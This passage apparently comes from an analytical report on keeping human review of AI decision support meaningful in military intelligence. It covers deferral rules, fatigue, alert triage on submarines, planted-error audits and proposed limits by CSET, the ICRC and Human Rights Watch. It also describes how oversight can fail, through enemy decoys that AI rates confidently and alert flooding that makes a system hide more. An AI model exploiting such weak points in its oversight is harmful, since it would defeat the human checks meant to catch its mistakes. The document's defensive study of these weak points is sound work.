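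The shoebox remains a standard design. *Design Patterns for Ubiquitous, Immersive, and Situated Analytics* (2026) describes it as a spatial workspace where analysts arrange findings into clusters, sequences or hypotheses. It warns that space runs out and that the arrangement can stop matching the evidence behind it. For example, a neat cluster labelled "missile unit" may still look convincing after two of its five reports have turned out to be wrong.

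### How Jigsaw works

Görg and colleagues built Jigsaw to help investigators follow connections across many short documents. They demonstrate it with an imaginary analyst who studies the 9/11 Commission's report, treating each of its 585 pages as a separate document. Software first picks out the people, places, organisations, dates and sums of money. The analyst removes errors, merges "George Bush" with "George W. Bush" and drops everything that appears on only one page. That leaves 369 people, 200 places, 252 organisations, 464 dates and 12 sums of money.

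Jigsaw treats two names as connected if they appear in the same document, and as more strongly connected the more documents they share. It does not record what the connection is, so the link between a terrorist and the official hunting him looks the same as the link between two accomplices.

The analyst sees this information in several linked windows. One lists the names by how often they occur. When she selects Osama bin Laden, who appears on 59 pages, the other lists reorder to put his strongest connections at the top. Another window shows every page as a small rectangle, grouped with pages that have similar text. It highlights the pages that mention him. She then selects a group of pages about the president and senior officials. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, is among the people most connected to that group, yet he has no connection to bin Laden.

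This makes her curious, so she opens the 26 pages that mention Rumsfeld. One describes a meeting on the night of the attacks at which he urged President Bush to think broadly about who might have harboured the attackers, including Iraq. She sorts the other pages by their similarity to that one and finds an earlier warning to Bush that Americans would die from terrorism within four years.

A filter for this search would have been hard to write, because the analyst did not know at the start that she would become interested in Rumsfeld. However, the gap she noticed may be partly due to page breaks, since names on facing pages do not count as connected. The clean-up is also a filter, because it drops names that appear only once. That makes sense when the aim is to find connections, but it would have removed someone like Kabila on the day he first appeared in the reports.

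In practice, this approach overlaps with the previous one. Görg and colleagues list Palantir's products among commercial tools that use visual analytics, and the Maven Smart System has an interactive map as well as ranked options.

### Layouts that learn from the analyst

In Jigsaw, the software decides which documents are similar. ForceSPIRE, a system described by Endert, Hossain and colleagues (2014), in *The human is the loop*, lets the analyst correct it by moving documents around the screen. In a simple version of the method, the distance between documents i and j is

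d(i, j) = √( Σₖ wₖ (xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)² ),

where xᵢₖ is the prominence of term k in document i and wₖ is the weight of that term. Software normally uses the weights to work out where to put the documents. ForceSPIRE can also run the calculation backwards, looking for weights that would explain where the analyst has put them.

Suppose the analyst drags the bakery report next to a report on fuel deliveries, and both mention the same road. The software gives the road more weight, and bread and fuel less. Other reports that mention the road then move towards the pair. Highlighting a phrase, writing a note or running a search also changes the weights.

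Endert and colleagues contrast this with keeping a human "in the loop", meaning software that occasionally stops to consult an expert. They argue that such software shows people results out of context and gives them controls that make sense only to someone who knows the algorithm. In their phrase, the human should be the loop, with the software learning from work the analyst is already doing.

Visual analytics tools also let users correct whole groups. In one demonstration, 1,000 points form a flower with four petals and a stalk. A standard clustering algorithm, set to find five groups, mixes parts of the stalk with the petals. The user then specifies that each petal should stay together and that the stalk should take points from all four existing groups. With this small amount of knowledge, which the algorithm had no way of finding, the method separates the petals and stalk cleanly.

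Software that learns what the analyst considers important, and adapts its layout to match, could narrow the search that Woods and colleagues wanted tools to widen. If the analyst has settled on the wrong explanation, the layout will bring supporting reports closer and may push the reports that don't fit to the edge of the screen. A button that restored the original layout would help, as would a critic that worked from different weights.

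Recent systems use language models to interpret the analyst's actions. In S-PRISM, which Tang and colleagues built, the analyst groups documents, highlights passages and adds notes, then asks the software to revise a report. One set of language models infers why the analyst made these changes, and another model edits only the parts of the report that the changes affect. The screen shows both the inferred reasons and the edits, so an analyst who moved a document just to make room can see whether the software wrongly treated the move as meaningful. *Agentic Reasoning and Refinement through Semantic Interaction* (2025) describes a similar system called VIS-ReAct.

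*LLM-Augmented Semantic Steering of Text Embedding Projection Spaces* (2026) applies this idea to the layout. A language model describes the analyst's apparent intent in plain words, which the analyst can edit. This description is easier to check than a list of weights, but it is still unclear how much an intent inferred from a few documents should affect all the others.

### Mapping what a summary leaves out

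Language models have also made it more urgent to use these displays to check summaries for omissions. Asking the model whether it covered everything only produces another answer that someone has to check. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a map instead. Two of the researchers work for the US Department of Defense.

The software places documents with similar content near one another. It then places each sentence of the summary at the average position of the documents that support it, weighted by how strongly each document matches the sentence. In a demonstration with 30 business articles and 30 science articles, the sentences gathered around articles on global infrastructure, and there were none near a cluster of 26 articles on dark matter and hypersonic engines. The analyst can see at a glance that the summary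 leaves out a large part of the collection.

An omission that large is easy to spot on the map. If the summary left out a single report about winter tyres, the map would show just one more dot without a sentence beside it, among many others. The map helps people find neglected topics, but a lone report that matters only in combination with another is much harder to spot.

The system also breaks each sentence into separate claims and marks whether the sources support or contradict them. In one example, it flagged a summary that called Hurricane Harvey a Category 5 storm at landfall, when it was Category 4 according to the sources. Another language model makes these judgments, using only passages that pass a similarity threshold. People can check its verdicts against the sources, but the tool depends in part on the kind of filter it is meant to expose. In a study with 18 participants, people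 answered more accurately with a spatial layout than with a plain list of documents.

It is less clear whether analysts will use such tools to look more widely. Six US intelligence analysts who tried VisPile mainly tested the functions that spared them reading. When the model missed a fact, one analyst could not tell whether the documents lacked it or the model had overlooked it. VisPile used GPT-3.5 Turbo, so its errors are weak evidence about current models, but the analyst's uncertainty could arise with any model. A button that searches the whole collection for documents related to the model's answer helped this analyst find a fact the model had not provided. This button is close to the critic that Woods and colleagues had in mind.

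### Displays for streaming data

The methods so far assume that the documents don't change while someone arranges them. In a data stream, new items keep arriving and the system stores only a small fraction of them. *Human Factors in Streaming Data Analysis* (Dasgupta, Arendt and colleagues, 2016) identifies four properties that make changes hard to perceive. Volume is the number of updates and velocity is their frequency. Variety means that the data come in different forms, which makes meaningful changes harder to pick out. Volatility means that normal behaviour is unknown or keeps shifting.

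Fraud detection is relatively manageable because updates may come hours or days apart and investigators can compare a payment with the customer's history. In a flood or cyberattack, updates arrive within seconds or minutes and nobody may know what normal looks like. This is a problem for displays that emphasise departures from expectations, because the software needs a baseline to measure them against.

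Designers also have to decide how long old data should stay visible. If a map deletes each vehicle's previous position immediately, an analyst can't see which way the vehicle is heading. If it keeps every position, the screen soon fills up. Any choice in between still hides older data, so an analyst whose display shows only the last hour could miss a slow build-up over several weeks.

Dasgupta and colleagues note that people monitoring fast streams typically depend on alerts. *Rethinking Visual Analytics for Streaming Data Applications* (Crouser, Franklin and Cook, 2017) adds that sharing the raw information among a large team takes too much communication. Supporters of visual analytics therefore accept that machines will select much of what people see in these settings. Their case is stronger for an investigation lasting days than for monitoring an air-defence screen.

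### Displays of the AI's own reliability

If machines must do some of the selecting, people need to know when the machines select badly. *War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) proposes displays of what is happening inside a model. A salience map, for example, marks the parts of an image that most influenced the output. If a detector reports a missile launcher but the map highlights the snow around the vehicle, the analyst has a reason to doubt the label.

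Feldman and colleagues were writing about autonomous weapons, but these displays could also serve decision support. They expect a working model's internal activity to look complex but not chaotic. They would have specialist operators watch this activity and switch to another model when one performed badly, so that commanders could concentrate on the mission. They did not test whether operators can tell a working model from a failing one by looking at the displays.

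A salience map also does little to reveal misses, because nobody will open the map for an image that the detector never flagged. Feldman and colleagues suggest running several models at once, which is more promising here. If one detector flags an image and another does not, the display can show the disagreement to a person, who then sees an image that one of the detectors would have hidden. However, two detectors trained on the same analysts' labels may well miss the same launchers.

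## The case for reviewing only the riskiest items

Suppose a detector flags 1,000 vehicles as possible missile launchers, and an analyst has time to check 50 of them properly. An analyst who starts with the highest scores will spend most of the shift confirming launchers that the detector identified correctly. Supporters of risk-based review would have the analyst check the 50 vehicles where a second look is most likely to change the outcome, and let machines handle the routine ones.

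A review is worth most when the machine is fairly likely to be wrong, the mistake would do serious harm and the reviewer has a good chance of correcting it. An analyst might spend half an hour checking a vehicle beside a school, even if the machine is fairly confident about it, and almost no time on a doubtful mark on a lorry that nobody plans to strike. If the image is so blurred that the analyst would also be guessing, it would be better to have another satellite take a new one.

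Under this approach, the machine's answer takes effect for every item that no person reviews. In decision support, that answer should trigger only a minor step, such as closing an alert or filing an image, because a person still has to decide on any strike. However, an unchecked label may become part of the evidence for that decision.

### Learning to defer

"Learning to defer" means training software to choose which cases to hand to a person. Such software has a classifier, which produces an answer, and a gate, which selects either that answer or a person's (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026, *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*). Engineers can train the gate on past cases for which they have the correct answer, the classifier's answer and the person's answer. The gate then learns where the classifier and the person each tend to go wrong. Simpler versions defer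 whenever the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out the best rule for a language model whose doubtful answers join a queue for a human expert. Let h be the share of the model's answers that are right at a given level of confidence, c the cost of a wrong answer and m the cost of one more review. The system should defer when

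c(1 − h) > m.

The left side is the expected loss from accepting the answer. The right side includes the expert's time and the extra delay for the cases queued behind this one.

Suppose analysts need 60 minutes to correct a wrong label and 5 minutes to review any label. With no queue, the system should send a person any label that is less than about 92% likely to be right. Accepting a label that is 85% likely to be right would lead to an average of 9 minutes of correction work, so the system sends it for review. Now suppose the queue is long and one more review adds 10 minutes of delay for other cases. The review then takes up 15 minutes in total, the cut-off falls to 75%, and the system accepts the same label without review. Analysts could therefore review a detection on a quiet morning but not an identical one during an offensive.

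In a test on medical questions, taking the queue into account was essential to keeping costs down once cases piled up, but made no difference when experts cleared each case before the next arrived. But Saketos and colleagues assume that the expert is always right. If the analyst in the example is right only 90% of the time, reviewing a label that is 85% likely to be right raises the chance that it is right by 5 percentage points instead of 15. That saves 3 minutes on average, which is less than the review takes even with no queue.

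Reviewers also get tired. Zhang and colleagues cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when a typical load was 50. Their software tracks how many cases a person has handled and is built on the assumption that accuracy rises briefly as the person warms up, then falls. In one version, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%. The software learns when to save the person for harder cases, within upper and lower limits on the person's share of the work. It beat methods that ignore fatigue, but the tests used simulated people whose fatigue followed the assumed curves.

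The choice of cases can affect how well people judge them. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer class made up about 3% of the training images. When the methods deferred roughly 10% of all cases, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the rare ones. This seems desirable because people see more of the cases the machine finds hard, but it also gives them an unusual mix.

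To test whether the mix of images affects accuracy, the researchers had 226 people sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. When half the images were smooth, people classified 72% of the smooth ones correctly. When 90% were smooth, this fell to 62%. The researchers suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer repeatedly. Studies of airport screening have found a different problem, in which people miss rare targets. The participants in the galaxy study were not experts and received no feedback, so trained analysts may do better. Even so, an analyst who has seen only doubtful fuel trucks for an hour might start calling some of them launchers. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven, which would take almost no effort.

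### Adaptive automation

Adaptive automation shifts work between people and machines in response to changes in the environment or in the person's condition or performance. Researchers proposed it in the 1990s, according to *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022). Operators could instead choose when to hand over work, but people tend to be overconfident and inaccurate about their own performance and workload.

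Part of the original aim was to give people more to do. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* traces the idea to studies in which people's performance declined quickly when their main job was to watch an automated system for failures. Designers responded by giving them occasional small manual tasks. This is a reason for an intelligence agency to send analysts some ordinary items even when the machine could handle them.

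Most of the evidence on adaptive automation is encouraging. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which each participant controlled an unmanned aircraft and a ground vehicle. The system took over part of the job when the participant got worse at spotting changes, and participants' attention was significantly better than without this help. In *Teaming with Technology*, Johnson pooled studies from industrial settings and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload, with moderate gains in performance and safety.

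But handing more work to a machine can slow people down when the machine fails. In an experiment reported in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, people with more automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve conflicts that the automation had missed. Military evidence is also more limited. De Greef and Arciszewski considered how to apply the idea at sea in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* evaluates it in a realistic command setting because most earlier research had been done in laboratories.

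Mental workload is also hard to measure. *A Systematic Review of Ground Truth Labeling and Prediction* examined 75 studies of software that estimates it. In about 28% of them, researchers checked the estimates against what operators reported afterwards. Sensors that read brain activity or heart rate measure workload more directly, but few crews would want to wear them on every watch.

### A design for submarines

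Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose estimating the crew's workload from what the vessel is doing. They consider a submarine's fire control technician, who tracks nearby vessels, plans the use of weapons and, in their concept, also watches a cybersecurity display covering nearly a thousand networked devices. Evidence of an intruder can appear in the same list as an outdated printer. Some alerts need repairs that the crew can't make at sea, and others will never clear because they result from how the system was installed.

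This leads to alert fatigue, in which people ignore alerts or close them hastily after too many have proved false or useless. In a survey that Conklin and colleagues cite, security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them and said that 83% were false. These figures need some caution because they come from Vectra AI, a security company. Hospitals have a similar problem. Between 85% and 99.4% of clinical alarms are invalid, and intensive care nurses can face 350 alarms per bed per day, or about one every four minutes. Staff then respond more slowly to real emergencies. It is reasonable to ignore a type of alert that is nearly always false, so telling people to be more vigilant is unlikely to fix the problem.

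The proposed system would give each AI-generated alert a risk score. The score would draw on the model's confidence and on features of its written reasoning, such as length. Long reasoning suggests a hard case, and it also takes longer to review. Separately, the system would estimate how much attention the crew can spare:

| Signal | Suggested rule for crew workload |
|---|---|
| Depth | High at periscope depth or in transit on the surface, low when deep |
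| Contacts (tracked vessels) | High above 15, medium from 5 to 15 |
| Manoeuvres | High after three or more in the past hour |
| Emergencies | High if, for example, there is a torpedo in the water or a person overboard |

The system would then choose one of four levels of review. It could handle the alert itself and log it, show the technician only the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning, request an audit of the whole chain, or, when the submarine can communicate, send the case to specialists ashore.

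Suppose the AI concludes in six steps that a computer's connection to an unfamiliar address is harmless. The technician might read all six steps on a quiet passage, but with 18 vessels nearby might see only the step in which the AI assumed that the connection came from a software update. Checking one step takes far less time, but it helps only if the system has picked out the step that is wrong.

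Conklin and colleagues also want the system to track exposure to attack, which rises when the submarine's external connections are active. The system would show fewer low-value alerts when workload is high and more when exposure is high. During a routine communications window, the technician has time to spare and an intrusion is more likely, so the system should show more alerts. While the submarine is evading a torpedo with no outside connection, most alerts can wait.

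The design is untested. Conklin and colleagues call their central claim, that this telemetry predicts how well people review alerts, a hypothesis, and say the rules need calibrating against recorded data. The rules leave open how to score a deep submarine with 20 contacts around it. The depth rule also fits poorly with the argument that the conditions that burden a crew cut it off from help, because it treats a deep submarine's crew as less busy even though the submarine is usually harder to reach.

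The design may also have a security hole. Its list of rules excludes some measures of alert volume because an attacker might influence them, but elsewhere the design uses alert volume to estimate the crew's capacity. An attacker who could flood the display with alerts might make the crew look overloaded, and the system would then show the technician less.

The researchers expect that hiding more alerts could make the technician trust the system too much, so they require two safeguards. The system must keep a log of every alert it handled alone, so that a reviewer can later inspect the decision to hide it, and it must force the technician to review a sample of alerts from time to time. Both seem necessary, but a log helps only if somebody reads it, and the technician will have little time to read it during busy periods, when the system hides the most alerts. Staff ashore might have to read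 it after the voyage, which could help improve the system but would be too late to stop an intrusion.

### Workload limits and planted errors

An organisation can also set a firm limit on how much each reviewer handles. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, level of risk and period of time. The report is about organisations that run many AI agents, but the problem is much the same for decision support. If 55 high-risk cases arrive in a shift and the limit is 40, the organisation must slow the system down, pause less important work or bring in more reviewers.

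A submarine can't bring in more reviewers, and staff at a headquarters under attack will be reluctant to slow down. The limit therefore works only if someone has the authority to enforce it when it is inconvenient, and it may also require a cap on how much the system produces. Without either, reviewers will probably glance at the extra 15 cases and approve them.

Reid and colleagues suggest watching for signs that this is already happening, including the age of the queue, approvals per hour, the time reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule the machine. Approvals that take four seconds each are a bad sign. A low rate of overruling is harder to interpret, because it could mean the machine is good or nobody is really checking.

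Planted errors help to tell these apart. The organisation inserts outputs that it knows to be wrong and counts how many the reviewers catch. For example, an agency might add 20 images of fuel trucks that it has deliberately labelled as launchers. If analysts catch 12, that suggests a catch rate of 60%, although with so few images the true rate could plausibly range from about 36% to 81%. The organisation can also have people examine real past cases with plenty of time and compare the results with what reviewers catch under normal pressure.

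These tests have drawbacks. Planted errors use up attention that the organisation is trying to save, and someone must remove any that a reviewer approves before they reach a real target list. The tests also cover only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. Still, they give a commander direct evidence about whether review is working, which a signature on each approval does not.

### How much should people review?

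If reviewers make mistakes, reviewing more alerts can make some results worse. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, model this for a security centre with three automated detectors. Together, the detectors flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. People review a share r of the alerts, picked at random, and the system acts automatically on the rest. The final rates of detection and false alarms are

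D = 0.984 × (0.90r + 1 − r)

F = 0.143 × (0.05r + 1 − r).

The 0.90 means a reviewer confirms 90% of true alerts and dismisses the other 10%. The 0.05 means the reviewer also confirms 5% of false alerts. All these inputs are illustrative, and the researchers did not test the model on data from a real security centre.

| Share of alerts reviewed | Attacks acted on | Harmless events acted on |
|---|---|---|
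| 12% | 0.971 | 0.126 |
| 25% | 0.959 | 0.109 |
| 100% | 0.885 | 0.007 |

The formulas reproduce these published figures, apart from a rounding difference in the first row, where detection is 0.972. Compared with 12% review, full review cuts false alarms to about one-eighteenth, but it also lowers detection by almost 9 percentage points.

In the model, 2% of events are attacks, so 10,000 events would include 200 attacks. If the centre reviewed all events instead of 12%, it would miss about 17 more attacks but have about 1,170 fewer false alarms, or nearly 70 fewer for each extra attack missed. That is probably not worth it if a false alarm means that someone loses access to a computer for ten minutes, but full review looks much better if a false alarm means shutting down a power station.

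Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that the best amount of review is between none and all, but their two formulas do not show this. Both results change linearly with the amount of review, so if each false alarm, missed attack and review carries a fixed penalty, the best choice is to review either everything or nothing. Reviewing only some alerts could be best if reviewers became less accurate as their load grew, which is plausible, but the model holds their accuracy constant. It could also be best if the system sent reviewers the most doubtful alerts first, as learning to defer tries to do, because each extra review would then do less good than the last.

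The assumption that the system acts on unreviewed alerts matters even more. It may suit a security centre that can disconnect a computer and reconnect it later, but in military targeting the system should not act until a person approves. If unreviewed alerts led to no action, the same inputs would give a detection rate of only about 0.106 at 12% review and 0.885 at full review, so more review would increase detection instead of reducing it. The model is therefore a reason to think carefully about what happens to unreviewed items, but only weak evidence for reviewing fewer of them in targeting.

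### When the machine is confident and wrong

The main objection to risk-based review is that the system will not flag errors it makes with high confidence. If a detector gives a well-made decoy a score of 0.98, the system will treat it as routine. An enemy has a strong incentive to create such cases, so the mistakes that matter most in war may be the ones the system rates as least risky.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They gave questions on science, factual knowledge, long documents and deception to GPT-5-mini, a small language model, and to more than 420 people. On the main test set, the model answered 68.9% correctly, and the people's majority answers were right 49.9% of the time. Using confidence to choose between them raised accuracy to 69.3%. The majority was right and the model wrong on 8.9%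 of questions, so even perfect selection could have added only about nine percentage points, and confidence was a poor predictor of which questions those were.

On the deception tasks, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. This is discouraging because people and the model had different strengths on some of these tasks. People were better at recognising familiar patterns of fraud, for example, while the model was better at spotting sabotage hidden in routine operations. A system with a reliable signal for when to ask a person could have used both strengths. But the people were not experts, and the study used only one model and was too small to reliably detect a gain of 0.4 points. Results might be considerably better with expert analysts and a different signal of risk.

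The problem can also sustain itself. Saketos and colleagues point out that a system learns whether the model was right only when it defers to a person. If the first few reviews make the model look better than it is, the system may start accepting its answers without the reviews that would have corrected the impression. Their solution is to assume that the model is about as unreliable as the evidence so far allows, which sends more cases to people early on. However, they also assume that the model's accuracy at each level of confidence never changes. Once there is enough evidence that high-confidence answers are reliable, the system may stop sending them for review, and it would not detect that a new enemy decoy was fooling the model.

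Supporters of risk-based review reply that people should also check a random sample of the items rated safe by the machine. A confident mistake is then as likely to be checked as any other item in that group. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes a system for financial fraud based on this idea. The system approves a payment automatically only if its fraud score is low and recent random audits show that payments with similar scores stay below a set error limit. Until the audits show this, analysts keep reviewing those payments.

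Deng tested the method by simulating audits on three collections of financial records. In simulations that assumed stable error rates over time, the system automated between 67% and 84% of cases. In one collection it automated 81%, but people still reviewed 43% of all cases, which implies that more than half of their work was auditing decisions the machine had already made. Too few audits delayed automation, while too many eventually increased people's workload. Guarding against confident mistakes therefore uses some of the same limited attention that reviewers need for other work.

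Deng also proves that past audits cannot guarantee today's error rate without some assumption about how quickly it can change. A bank may be able to base a reasonable assumption on years of records, and disputes and investigations eventually reveal many of its mistakes. An army facing an enemy who changes tactics has much less evidence to base one on, and it may never learn whether the vehicle in an unreviewed image was a launcher.

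## The case for limits, testing and trained users

An army at war may never learn how often its filters are wrong, but it can decide beforehand where people may use a system, who is qualified to use it and how much of its output they must check. Supporters of this approach argue that no display or alert can ensure oversight by itself, because the analyst does not control the deadline, the length of the queue or the purpose of the system.

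One camp would keep using AI decision support tools and build safeguards around them, while the other would slow or stop some uses until people can properly check what they approve.

### Safeguards around the tools

CSET, which is in the first camp, would start by having commanders authorise a system for a particular time, place and purpose, and withdraw the authorisation when conditions change. Armed forces already treat some weapons this way. The US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, can fire on its own, but crews may switch on that setting only under strict conditions.

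Such limits matter because software often fails in surroundings that differ from its training data. CSET gives the example of a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. If engineers trained it on Houston, it might do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. A commander might therefore authorise a launcher detector for use in a desert, but require a second source for every detection once the unit moves to snow-covered ground.

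The right limits also depend on who uses the tool. CSET thinks a language model that summarises reports may suit a trained intelligence officer but not a senior commander, who may lack the background to notice a missing warning sign. Limiting the tool to trained users only partly solves the problem of omissions, because even the officer needs some idea of what the reports contain to notice a gap.

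CSET's report recommends that operators learn in the classroom and through practice, and those who support lethal decisions could also sit an exam for a formal qualification. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, gives an example of what users need to understand. A system could report a 90% chance of an uprising, or that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same warning signs. Given the second version, a trained commander can ask how many cases there were, because nine out of ten is much weaker evidence than 900 out of 1,000.

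The paper also advises commanders to accept that some uncertainty will never go away. Thousands of tosses can show that a coin is fair, but not how it will land next, and an enemy's next move may be just as hard to predict.

A unit full of qualified operators can still use a system badly, for example if its commander allows ten seconds for each detection. CSET therefore wants whole units certified too, and certified often because their working conditions keep changing. Each unit would log how it used the system and share the results with data scientists and testing experts.

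Each unit would also have a responsible AI officer, modelled on the safety officers who already deal with weapons and workplace accidents. The officer would advise operators, pass on new research and report mistakes to a central database that other units could search. CSET suggests publishing some of these reports, which could help other armed forces avoid the same failures and might make a rival less likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack.

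### What each role can see

Under these proposals, each person would see a different part of the problem:

| Role | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The items on the screen, with their scores and sources | Items the filter discarded |
| Commander | The proposed action, the military aim and the number of staff on shift | Whether anyone opened the images behind the proposal |
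| Certifiers and data scientists | Logs, test results and error rates over many cases | The true contents of images nobody checked |
| Responsible AI officer | Mistakes that people in the unit report | Mistakes nobody noticed |

A launcher that the detector misses could go unnoticed, because the operator never sees it, the commander receives no proposal to strike it and the officer has nothing to report. Certifiers could find these misses only by running the detector on images they know contain launchers. If they tested only how well a unit handles the items on its screen, they would leave out the errors that nobody else can find.

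The comparison with safety officers is also imperfect, because people usually know when a weapon goes off by accident but may not know when a strike hits the wrong target. If a detector labels a fuel truck as a launcher and a strike destroys it, the unit may record a success.

The officer's limited authority is another weak point. CSET describes the officer as an adviser who reports problems to a higher authority, while the commander decides on deployment. An officer who finds that analysts are approving detections in four seconds can report this, but a commander in the middle of an offensive may keep using the system anyway. Probasco and colleagues cite reports that Israeli forces relaxed their review of one system's output after October 2023. The role would be much stronger if the higher authority could suspend a system quickly.

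### Restricting what people cannot check

The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains 16 preliminary recommendations on decision support. The ICRC accepts that careful use could protect civilians, for example by alerting forces to their presence or helping planners choose a munition that does less damage around the target. But it wants users to ask whether to use a system at all before asking how. It would keep decision support out of nuclear command and control. Elsewhere, it would restrict each system to tasks and settings for which it has been rigorously tested and reviewed.

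The ICRC says that people judging whether an attack is lawful must never rely on the system's output alone and must check it against all other information reasonably available. This check works only if the other information is independent. On a platform that merges many sources, an analyst might "confirm" a detection in a satellite image with a drone video that the same detector has labelled.

The ICRC also wants armed forces to preserve "tactical patience" by deliberately slowing down at certain points in planning. If a review after an operation finds a problem with reliability, safety or legal compliance, the ICRC says they should stop using the system until they have modified, retested and reviewed it again. It asks designers not to overwhelm users with information, but its recommendations set no limit on how many targets a system may recommend. For autonomous weapons, it does propose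 limiting the number of engagements. A similar limit for decision support seems worth considering, because someone who must approve hundreds of recommendations a day has little opportunity to slow down.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) goes further, calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. To lift it, states would have to meet several conditions, such as keeping the speed and scale of operations within users' cognitive capacities and making systems reliable, explainable and traceable.

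Human Rights Watch argues that armed forces are adopting these systems faster than anyone can test them. Engineers struggle to prove mathematically that such a system is reliable, so they depend on simulations and trials, which reveal only some of the ways it can fail. Data from one war may also be a poor guide to another. CSET says a commander should withdraw a system when conditions change. Human Rights Watch considers this insufficient because the law requires attackers to be able to anticipate a system's effects before they use it.

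In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, written for the British campaign group Article 36, Guyot and Moyes (2026) argue that states should stop using AI to recommend targets until international rules are in place. They also think people should have a right to keep their personal data out of these systems. Some states say the technology could protect civilians, but Guyot and Moyes reply that the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation.

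The scope of these limits depends on what "basis" means. The ICRC rules out AI output as the sole basis for judging an attack, Guyot and Moyes want rules against it as the primary basis, and Human Rights Watch's moratorium covers its use as "the basis". In a hypothetical case, a detector flags a vehicle, an analyst spends 20 minutes comparing it with intercepted messages and a second image, and a commander approves a strike. The ICRC would probably accept this if people had tested the detector for that use. It is less clear whether the others would, because people did the checking but would never have looked at the vehicle without the detector. A workable rule would have to specify whether AI output counts as a basis for an attack when it determines what people look at.

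Academic critics tend to focus on how the tools affect human judgement. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) summarises their objections. The way a system presents options can shape a decision before the commander has weighed them. People may trust its output too readily, or act when it would be better to wait. They may also remain formally in charge without meaningful control, and over time commanders may get worse at thinking strategically.

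Human Rights Watch adds that the law requires judgements that statistics cannot replace. A commander can use an estimate of four civilian deaths, but must still judge whether destroying one launcher would justify them.

Wood and colleagues also point out that an objection to one kind of system may not apply to another. Software that identifies a person from a photograph can fail in different ways from software that summarises intercepted messages, so it makes little sense to approve or ban "AI" as a whole. This is a good reason to write limits for particular functions. Limits on recommending targets, for instance, could be much stricter than limits on planning fuel deliveries.

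### When the workload outgrows the staff

All of these safeguards assume that people have time to check. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) argues that hiring more reviewers may only delay the point at which they can't keep up. The paper looks at patent offices, courts and academic peer review, where AI makes it easier to submit more work. In December 2025, Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before.

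Reviewers can properly review every item in a given period only if the number of items multiplied by the hours each one needs is no greater than the hours they have. Naito cites research that gives some evidence from patent offices of what happens when time runs short. Examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

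Now suppose that the total load V × L grows by a fixed percentage g each year, while the organisation adds the same number of hours each year. If s is the initial capacity divided by the initial load, and a is the yearly addition as a share of initial capacity, the load overtakes capacity after t years, where

(1 + g)ᵗ = s(1 + at).

The load grows exponentially while capacity grows linearly, so the load eventually exceeds capacity, however much spare capacity there is at the start.

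If NGA's data tripled in five years, the fast end of its forecast, that would mean growth of about 25% a year. If the work of checking alerts grew at that rate, an agency that began with twice the hours it needed and added 20 hours of daily capacity each year would fare as follows:

| Year | Hours of review needed per day | Hours available per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 156 | 240 |
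| 4 | 244 | 280 |
| 5 | 305 | 300 |
| 10 | 931 | 400 |

The agency would fall behind just before the end of the fifth year, and by the tenth it could properly review only 43% of the alerts. Doubling both the original staff and the yearly hiring would delay the shortfall by about four years, while halving the growth of the load to 12.5% a year would delay it by about eight.

Even a very good filter only postpones the shortfall if the load keeps growing. Naito calculates that with fixed staff and growth of 30% a year, permanently removing 95% of the load would postpone it by 11.4 years.

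The mathematics is sound, but its assumptions may not fit military intelligence. Naito limits the argument to fields where anyone can submit work and excludes those where an institution controls its own caseload. Intelligence agencies fall between the two. They decide how many satellites to launch, but not how many vehicles the enemy moves or how many messages it sends.

Better tools could also reduce the time each item takes to review. If that time fell by 20% a year while the number of items rose by 25%, the workload would stay the same. AI is improving fast enough that this is quite possible for some tasks. But it is hard to tell whether reviewers have become faster at checking or have started to trust the tool and check less.

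Naito proposes capping the work that an institution's reviewers take on. The institution would use its own records to find the workload at which errors start to rise, and set the cap below it. With a cap of 100 hours a week, for example, any work beyond that would wait until the next week. This protects the quality of review, but the backlog can grow without limit unless the institution also restricts what enters the queue. Naito would do that by making very long or numerous submissions more costly. In simulations based on assumed growth rates, the shortfall typically came three years later under the full design than with added reviewers alone. In most of the simulations, that advantage disappeared if the design's effect on the load wore off within about six years.

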